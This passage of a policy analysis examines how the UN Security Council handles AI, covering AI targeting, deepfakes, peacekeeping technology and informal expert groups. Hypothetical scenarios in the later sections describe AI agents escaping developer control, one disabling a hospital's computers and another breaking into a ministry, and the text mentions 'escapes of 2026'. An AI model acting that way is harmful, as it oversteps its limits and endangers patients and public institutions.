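In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that Israeli officers in the Gaza war had often taken only seconds to approve human targets suggested by an AI system. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said that its systems only help analysts, who make their own checks. The army therefore acknowledges using software, but the software's role in any particular death is disputed.

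António Guterres has been careful in describing AI's role in targeting. In his annual report on the protection of civilians in May 2025, the first with a section on new technologies, he wrote that AI had "reportedly" been used to select targets at high speed and volume. He also warned about automation bias, people's tendency to trust what a computer suggests. In November 2026, according to Xinhua, he told the Council that wars had become "proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting", but he still described the influence of algorithms on life-and-death decisions as reported.

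A UN panel of experts on Libya reported in March 2021 that drones and other weapons had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating forces. The panel said that these systems could attack without a data link to their operator, but this describes a capability and doesn't establish that they did so in Libya. The Turkish manufacturer of the Kargu-2, a drone the panel named, said that an operator has to approve each attack.

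Mishra's *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council* reports that Guterres told the Council in September 2025 that he wanted a treaty by the end of 2026 banning weapons that operate without human control. Fourteen months later he was still asking governments to start negotiating one. By March 2026 the Council had held no meeting devoted to these weapons, and several governments want to keep the subject in the Geneva talks.

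In 2023, while Sudan was at war, an anonymous TikTok account published what it called leaked recordings of the country's deposed president, Omar al-Bashir. The BBC found that the speaker's words matched another man's earlier broadcasts, which suggests someone had run those broadcasts through voice-conversion software. In March 2022 a crude fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to surrender. Ukrainians quickly recognised it as a fake. Nobody has shown that either forgery caused violence.

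Guterres told the Council in November 2026 that a fabricated voice or video "can derail a peace process or incite violence", Yeni Şafak reported. He added that such attacks often aim to silence female politicians and peacemakers. A fake could plausibly derail peace talks, since negotiators in a civil war often have to decide within hours whether a threatening message is real. But no public investigation is known to have traced the failure of peace talks to an AI fake.

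Disinformation made without AI has done more documented harm. In December 2022, a disinformation campaign preceded an attack at Aqibiyah, in southern Lebanon, that killed one peacekeeper and injured three others. In Sudan, harmful social media posts reportedly contributed to the killing of dozens of people. AI makes such material cheaper to produce and more convincing, but these cases show that people can incite violence without it.

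UN missions hold sensitive information, such as the names of witnesses and the routes of patrols. Governments have warned of hacking against missions, but Security Council Report's study describes no confirmed case. The clearest warning comes from outside the UN, where the International Committee of the Red Cross disclosed in January 2022 that intruders had reached the data of more than 515,000 vulnerable people, many of them separated from their families by war.

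Lawyers disagree over whether deleting civilian data in wartime counts as attacking a civilian "object". States also disagree about how the laws of war apply to cyber operations. Britain and the United States say that a cyber operation can be an attack under those laws, while Russia sees no basis for judging such operations under them and China urges caution. A Council text condemning an AI agent's destruction of hospital records in a war would run into these disputes.

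The theme of protecting civilians does cover wars without peacekeepers, including those in Gaza and Ukraine. The Council discusses the Secretary-General's report on it each year, so AI already comes up regularly. But members have kept technology out of at least one resolution on the theme. When they adopted resolution 2573, on infrastructure that civilians need to survive, in April 2021, several warned of cyberattacks on electricity, water and hospitals, but the text did not mention such attacks. China and Russia also stress sovereignty and the risk that some governments will use the protection of civilians for political ends.

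### What missions do with technology themselves

Peacekeeping missions were using new technology before the Council began discussing AI. In December 2012, after M23 rebels had briefly captured Goma, the Secretary-General proposed giving MONUSCO, the UN mission in Congo, unarmed surveillance drones. In January the Council took note of the plan, but only for Congo and on a case-by-case basis. In March 2013, in resolution 2098, it told the mission to use drones to watch for arms crossing the eastern border, and the first one flew that December.

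The UN then moved from aircraft to data. A panel of experts told it in 2014 that peacekeeping was "well behind the curve" on technology. From 2015, missions logged incidents in a shared database that shows where violence is increasing. Another system, tested in the Central African Republic in 2019, puts incident reports, patrol plans, images and video on one map. A third tool analyses FM radio in dozens of local languages to find hate speech and false claims, which matters where more people own a radio than a smartphone.

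The use of generative AI is at an earlier stage. The UN's political and peacekeeping departments have run a trial of Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, partly to assess its effect on information security. The mission in Cyprus is building an agent that searches its historical records, and the mission in the Central African Republic is developing one to help combine its analysis. Nobody has reported that a mission lets AI decide where to send troops.

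Forecasting violence is the most ambitious idea. A model could combine radio, patrol reports and satellite images to estimate which villages face an attack next week. But the forecasts would depend heavily on the data. If patrols rarely visit a district, the database will show little violence there, and a mission using a model trained on it may send even fewer patrols. Missions already have trouble entering incidents consistently and on time.

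At the November 2026 debate, governments and UN officials readily praised AI's uses in peacekeeping and protecting civilians. Guterres mentioned logistics, evacuating the wounded with uncrewed vehicles, and consulting thousands of people during peace talks instead of a small group. India's ambassador, Harish Parvathaneni, said that AI tools and satellite images could help the UN anticipate crises, according to the Free Press Journal's *AI Must Not Replace Human Judgement*. The Latvian news site Mixnews reported that Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, spoke of monitoring ceasefires and protecting people from drones, an industry he said is growing fast in Latvia.

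The NYU Center on International Cooperation expects the peacekeeping side of AI to meet the least resistance, but Council members do not all agree on it. Early drafts of the Council's October 2024 statement on science included a promise to consider scientific advances in peace operations and early warning, but one member had it removed. Russia told the meeting that the Council should not encroach on the General Assembly committee that deals with peacekeeping.

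### Objections from host governments

A mission that collects information about a country's rebels also learns about its army. At the Council's 2021 debate on technology and peacekeeping, China said missions should consult host countries before using surveillance technology and should not harm their "national, public and information security". Parvathaneni also wanted the use of new technology in conflicts to respect sovereignty.

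In the first dispute over drones, the objection came from a neighbor of the host country. Congo, the host, supported the drones, but Rwanda, which had just joined the Council, objected that Africa should not become a laboratory for foreign intelligence devices. UN experts had accused Rwanda of supporting M23, which it denied, and the drones would be watching its border. Rwanda did not stop them. A neighboring government can have as much to fear from a mission's sensors as the host does, but the mission does not need its consent.

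The dispute in Mali was more serious. In May 2023 the UN human rights office reported that Malian troops and foreign fighters had killed at least 500 people in the village of Moura the year before. The government had not let the UN's investigators into Moura, so they relied on interviews and satellite images. Mali called the use of the images espionage. In June it asked the Council to withdraw the UN mission without delay, and two weeks later the Council ended the mandate. Mali and the UN had also quarrelled over flights, access and troop rotations, so the images were only one cause.

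Host governments can object to a mission's public statements as well as to what it observes. Mali expelled the UN mission's spokesman in July 2022, and two weeks later Congo told MONUSCO's spokesman to leave over his remarks on the fight against M23. A mission would risk the same response if it publicly exposed a fake recording that came from the host government's supporters.

AI would make these arguments harder. A forecast may identify the host's own soldiers as the likely attackers. If a foreign company's software processes the mission's records, the host may suspect that the company's government can read them. The host may also ask to see the forecasts, and sharing them could help an abusive army find its enemies. The UN has adopted principles on data protection and human oversight, but these bind the UN and do not settle who else will see the data.

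One safer arrangement would be for the mission and the host government to agree in advance what information the mission may collect, how long it may keep that information and who may see it. They could attach these terms to the agreement they normally sign on the mission's legal status. Hosts would probably use the talks to restrict monitoring of their own forces, as Mali did without any agreement on information.

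### Ten missions, soon nine

The UN had 11 peacekeeping operations at the start of 2026. The one in Western Sahara closed on 31 October after 35 years, according to Global Issues' *UN peacekeeping chief warns of ‘security vacuum’ as Blue Helmets leave Lebanon* (2026). That leaves ten, if the Council closed no others during the year. UNIFIL, the force in southern Lebanon, is due to stop operating on 31 December, which would leave nine.

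Only four of those nine missions have a mandate to protect civilians: those in Congo, the Central African Republic, South Sudan and Abyei. The others mostly observe old ceasefire lines, such as those in Cyprus and the Golan. The four protection missions are also shrinking. In October 2025 the UN said it would cut about a quarter of its peacekeepers because governments, above all the United States, had not paid enough.

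The closures show how easily the Council can lose a mission that reports to it. The mission in Western Sahara lapsed without a vote to end it. Russia vetoed an American draft that would have renewed it and reshaped it around Moroccan sovereignty, and Russia's own draft, a simple one-year renewal, did not get the nine votes it needed. Any paragraph on AI in the mission's mandate would have expired too.

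In Lebanon, the host state's support was not enough to keep the UN peacekeeping mission, UNIFIL. Peacekeeping chief Jean-Pierre Lacroix said Lebanese officials were unanimous in wanting a UN presence, according to Associated Press' *UN peacekeeping chief says major questions hang over southern Lebanon*. But the Council had decided in August 2025 to end the mandate, under pressure from the United States and Israel, which said UNIFIL had failed to stop the armed group Hezbollah from building up its forces. ABC News' *UN peacekeepers are preparing to leave southern Lebanon* (2026) reported on 27 November that there was still no plan for what would follow.

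Lebanon would have been a useful place to gather evidence. Pagers exploded there in 2024, it borders Israel, whose army is among those most often linked to AI targeting, and UNIFIL had about 7,500 peacekeepers there in early November to monitor violations. A small unarmed observer group will stay after UNIFIL leaves, but Lacroix doubts that it can operate without troops to protect it.

For the missions that remain, technology is mainly a physical danger. On 13 December 2025 drones hit the Abyei mission's logistics base at Kadugli, in Sudan, killing six Bangladeshi peacekeepers and injuring nine. The Council condemned the attack, and the UN Secretariat had already argued that missions needed defences against drones. Such defences are a more urgent use of a small budget than preparing for deepfakes.

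A study for the UN's 2025 peacekeeping conference went further and proposed specialists, which it called "digital blue helmets", who might prevent intrusions into a country's computer systems. Some governments doubted this was feasible. Such a mandate looks unlikely for now, because members are asking missions to return to core security and political tasks and there is less money to spend.

### Two incidents in Bangui

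Two hypothetical incidents in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, show what a peacekeeping mission could and could not do. In the first, someone uses a clone of an army commander's voice to claim that UN peacekeepers are arming rebels, and a crowd gathers at the peacekeepers' base.

The mission already has most of what it needs to respond. Its radio and social media monitoring may pick up the recording, the real commander can deny it on air, and patrols can keep people away from the gate. The mission reports what happened, and the Council can condemn it and strengthen the mandate at the next renewal. The Council could also put whoever ordered the recording on the sanctions list for that country. The government has consented to the mission, and the victims and the place are known.

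In the second incident, an American developer loses control of an AI agent during a test, and the agent disables a hospital's computers in Bangui. The mission can lend generators and doctors and inform UN headquarters, and the Secretary-General can include the incident in his next report. That would give the Central African government a regular occasion to raise it, which Australia does not have. But the mission would have no more power over the developer than an emergency mission modelled on the UN's Ebola response would.

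Missions and aid agencies have occasionally contacted companies directly. In Ethiopia, aid organisations persuaded social media companies to remove threats against their staff, and in October 2021 Kenya invited Facebook, Twitter and TikTok to an Arria-formula meeting on hate speech. A mission could ask an AI company to close the account used to make a cloned-voice recording. This would depend on the company's goodwill, and it would not help if someone had made the recording with a model running on their own computer.

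A general clause on AI in these mandates would also leave out the main frontier developers, because the Council addresses mandates to the mission, the host government and the parties to a conflict. Neither Washington nor Beijing would invite a mission. At the November debate, Rinkēvičs called for testing models before release, independent evaluation and sharing information about incidents. Those measures would have helped with the escapes of 2026, but peacekeepers cannot carry them out.

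An autonomous weapon may be the closest a peacekeeping mission comes to dealing with loss of control of AI. If an armed group in eastern Congo used a drone that chose its own targets, and it attacked a market that nobody had selected, MONUSCO could investigate on the spot and the Council could respond under the existing mandate. A Council resolution would then describe a specific military AI failure, with a place, a date and named victims. This would also alarm the permanent members that are building such weapons, and the NYU Center on International Cooperation expects them to resist regulation of military AI.

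## What can members build if no AI resolution passes?

If the permanent members resist rules on AI, other members can still organise work that nobody can veto. Since 2018, supporters of climate security have built a small UN office, a network of advisers, an expert group for Council members, and a set of pledges that members can sign. The Council voted on none of these, and they continued after Russia vetoed the climate resolution in 2021.

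### A UN office and its advisers

The Climate Security Mechanism began in late 2018, when the UN's political affairs department, development programme and environment programme pooled their expertise. The peacekeeping department has since joined. The agencies made the arrangement among themselves, so they did not need the permanent members' consent. Fourteen donors pay for the work through a shared fund, so a government that dislikes it cannot simply cut it from the UN's regular budget.

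The Climate Security Mechanism contributed to 40 risk assessments and political analyses in 2025, according to its *CSM Annual Progress Report* (2026). It also helped Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger complete what it calls the world's first national plans on climate, peace and security. Mali took part two years after sending UN peacekeepers home, so this kind of help can reach governments that reject a mission. These are the Mechanism's own counts of its activity, and they do not show that it prevented any violence.

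The office had ten climate advisers in the field in 2025. Seven worked in UN missions and offices, including in Afghanistan, Somalia and South Sudan, and three worked with regional organisations. The adviser in Somalia supported a $100 million climate project. Posting an adviser requires a host organisation and a salary, but not a Council vote. A mission has more reason to listen to its adviser if its mandate includes a paragraph on climate, but the Pacific Islands Forum, which has no Council mandate, received an adviser in 2025 at its members' request.

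The advisers can also lose their place when a mission closes, as the one in Iraq did at the end of 2025, and they depend on donors. In May 2026 the governments that steer the office asked for "predictable" support and multi-year contributions in the *New York Call for Action on Climate, Peace and Security* (German Mission to the UN, 2026), probably because the funding is not secure.

### An expert group and a set of pledges

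In July 2020, ten of the Council's fifteen members and three incoming members announced an informal expert group on climate and security, according to Security Council Report's *Climate Change and Security* (2021). France and the United Kingdom were the only permanent members among them. The group first met that November, when researchers from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, briefed it on Somalia. China and Russia stressed that the group had no formal standing as a Council body.

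The group gives diplomats information before they negotiate. It met twice in the first eight months of 2021 and five times in the same period of 2025. The 2025 meetings covered particular places, such as Haiti and the Sahel, and often came shortly before the Council discussed them or renewed a mandate, according to Security Council Report's *November 2025 Monthly Forecast*. Members have also travelled together, visiting Nigeria in 2024 and Chad in December 2025, where eight of them spent six days, according to Building Trust's *Slovenia on the UN Security Council*.

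Malta, Mozambique, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, all elected members at the time, made the pledges in March 2023. Africanews (2023) reported 15 pledges. Nobody checks whether signatories keep them. Signatories promise, among other things, to hold at least one Council meeting on climate and security during their term, coordinate their plans with other members' presidencies, and try to add climate language to Council texts. They also promise to encourage UN briefers to cover the subject and to speak jointly to the press (Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, *Statement of Joint Pledges Related to Climate, Peace and Security*, 2023).

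The expert group and the pledges have both continued after the elected members that started them left the Council. The expert group's elected founders had all left by the end of 2022, and the four that wrote the pledges had left by the end of 2024. Nine Council members were signatories to the pledges in 2025. Four of them left at the end of the year and two newcomers, Latvia and Liberia, signed, which left seven in February 2026, according to the United Nations' *Joint stakeout on Libya*. Supporters therefore have to recruit new signatories every year.

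### What the change in Washington did

New America's *Climate Change, Peace and Security, and the UN Group of Friends* records that the United States joined the Group of Friends on Climate and Security, a wider coalition of UN members, under Joe Biden. By November 2025, Security Council Report was listing the United States with China and Russia as having strong reservations about the Council's work on climate and security. Trump had told the General Assembly that September that climate change was "the greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world".

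The United States could not close the expert group or stop other members from signing pledges. It could more easily change the formal texts that this work was meant to influence, and the 2026 mandate for South Sudan left climate out. Kyed and Chambers think American opposition may be a bigger problem than Chinese or Russian opposition because it comes with funding cuts. They suggest that supporters sometimes write about floods, droughts or food shortages instead of "climate change".

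Supporters of work on AI could do the same. The United States objects to global governance of AI, so a paragraph about cyber intrusions at hospitals or ministries might pass where one about frontier models would not. But the paragraph on intrusions would not cover how developers test their systems.

### Which AI proposals have begun

None of the following proposals requires a resolution on AI. In March 2026 Security Council Report recommended an informal expert group on technology, voluntary commitments, and an aide memoire (a reference document that collects wording the Council has already agreed on). In September the NYU Center on International Cooperation recommended recurring briefings on AI and better use of the Council's existing expert bodies.

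| Proposal | Who could start it | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert group on technology | Any willing members | Latvia and Greece have set up a group on emerging threats, with a first session due that month |
| Voluntary commitments | Any willing members | No set of pledges is known; four members made a single statement in December 2025 |
| Record of agreed language | The UN Secretariat | Security Council Report has published a preliminary version; no official one is known |
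| Recurring briefings | Each month's Council president | At least one formal meeting on AI a year since 2023, with no fixed schedule |
| Use of existing expert bodies | The bodies themselves, within their mandates | Partly begun: the team monitoring Islamic State and al-Qaida sanctions reports on AI |

The group that Latvia and Greece have set up is the furthest along. Its broad subject fits Security Council Report's advice to avoid a remit that new technology could quickly make obsolete. Sceptics can probably tolerate it because, according to Yeni Şafak, Latvia has left global AI rules to the General Assembly.

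Greece leaves the Council on 31 December 2026, so Latvia will need a new partner within weeks of the planned first session. Latvia's own term ends a year later. The December 2025 statement has the same weakness, because only one of its four signatories, France, will be on the Council in 2027.

Voluntary commitments could help if no AI resolution passes. Security Council Report suggests that participating members hold an open debate on technology every year and write a short handover note at the end of each presidency. It bases this on the commitments on women, peace and security that Ireland, Kenya and Mexico began in 2021. More than 20 current and former Council members, including permanent members, have endorsed those commitments. But members have kept them unevenly, and much of the recent activity has been strategy meetings and joint press appearances.

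The aide memoire would save negotiators from drafting each text from scratch. A diplomat who wanted a paragraph on fabricated recordings could look up the wording all fifteen members accepted for South Sudan and adapt it. The UN's humanitarian office has kept a similar document on the protection of civilians since 2002, but the Council asked for it. Secretariat officials might hesitate to compile one on technology without a request, especially if Russia objected. Members can use Security Council Report's version in the meantime.

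Briefings on AI happen at least once a year, but a different country has convened each of the five formal meetings since 2023. In September 2025 Slovenia asked for regular briefings by the Secretary-General, which would not depend on a Council president's interest. Early drafts of the October 2024 statement on science encouraged the Secretary-General to cover scientific advances in his reports and mentioned expert advice for the Council, but negotiators removed both passages. An informal group can still provide expert advice, since it needs nobody's agreement to invite a speaker.

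### What an informal group could do about an AI incident

Suppose another developer's agent breaks into a ministry in a country where the UN has a mission. The group's chairs could invite the ministry, the developer and independent investigators to a closed meeting within days, and circulate a summary of the facts and options without attributing views to any member. Members would then have the same information, and perhaps a draft paragraph, before the next mandate renewal. This would be useful because, as Security Council Report points out, one cyber incident can involve civilians, sanctions and terrorism at once, while each existing committee sees only its own part.

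The group could not make the developer attend or hand over its logs, and attending meetings would not commit members to anything. It also could not order an investigation under Article 34, put anyone on a sanctions list or require a government to report the next incident, because these need a decision by the Council or one of its committees.

The climate group also has better sources than an AI group would have. It can hear from UN staff in places affected by floods and drought, but the UN has no staff inside AI companies. An adviser on AI in a peacekeeping mission could report on fake recordings and drone attacks, but would know nothing about a training run in California. The group could ask to visit a developer, as the climate group visited Chad, but it would see only what the company and its government chose to show. Britain's AI Security Institute would be an easier first visit, because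 it tests models before release and the British government wants the Council to discuss AI.

### Preparation or substitute?

Supporters of informal work hope it will lead to a resolution as diplomats learn the subject, get used to seeing it on the programme and test wording in small texts. The Council's record on small arms gives this view some support. According to Security Council Report, members first debated small arms as a separate theme in 1999, and in 2001 governments adopted a programme of action at a UN conference convened by the General Assembly. The Council wrote arms controls into its decisions on particular wars, and in 2013 it adopted its first general resolution, with Russia abstaining instead of vetoing it. If AI took as long from its first formal meeting, a resolution would come in 2037.

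But the Council had also adopted six presidential statements on small arms by 2007, so its work on them was far from informal. Two of Security Council Report's other models, the expert group on the protection of civilians and the commitments on women, peace and security, came years after the Council had passed general resolutions on those subjects. Both helped members carry out what they had already agreed. Climate is the closest model for AI because its supporters have had to work without a general resolution.

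The climate record gives only modest support to the hope that informal work can lead to a resolution. Ireland and Niger chaired the Council's informal expert group on climate and security in 2021 and wrote that year's draft resolution, so leading the group did not make them give up on a formal text. The draft drew support from 113 states, but neither China nor Russia voted for it. The group had been meeting for a year by then, and its work does not seem to have persuaded either country that the subject belonged in the Council. According to Kyed and Chambers, China has since become more willing to acknowledge climate risks, especially when African governments raise them.

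Critics can argue that informal work ends up replacing a resolution, because opponents of a resolution can point to the expert group as proof that the Council is dealing with the subject, and supporters can count meetings and press statements as progress. Supporters of climate security have added pledges and field visits since the 2021 veto, but the Council has adopted no general text on climate since its 2011 presidential statement. Kyed and Chambers now advise them to protect existing language rather than seek a thematic resolution. That is sensible given the likely vetoes, but it makes the informal work the goal for now.

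The order of events suggests that the veto caused this, and that the informal work filled the gap. The risk that informal work will replace a resolution is greater for AI, because no member is known to have put a draft to a vote. The climate vote at least showed that twelve members were in favour and made Russia defend its position. If the new expert group meets for years and nobody proposes a resolution, other governments will not know whether one is impossible or its supporters have stopped trying. Latvia could reduce that risk by circulating a short draft on incident reporting before its term ends.

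The NYU Center on International Cooperation gives a different reason to keep talking. It argues that when Council debates, General Assembly resolutions and the Secretary-General's reports keep repeating an idea such as "meaningful human control", they help to create customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they accept them as legally binding. This could happen, but almost two decades of Council debates on climate have produced no obvious rule of this kind, and speeches count for less when the states with the most advanced technology act differently.

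Climate law has developed further through the General Assembly and the ICJ. In March 2023, after a campaign led by Vanuatu, the Assembly asked the court what states owe each other on climate change. In July 2025, according to Security Council Report, the court answered that states must act with due diligence to prevent activities under their jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm to the climate system. The opinion is not binding, but no permanent member could veto the request.

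The Assembly could ask the ICJ a similar question about AI systems that companies build in one country and that cause harm in another. Australia would have an interest in the answer. The court would have less law to draw on, however. In the climate case it could rely on three decades of treaties, but no treaty yet sets out what governments must do to keep frontier AI under control.
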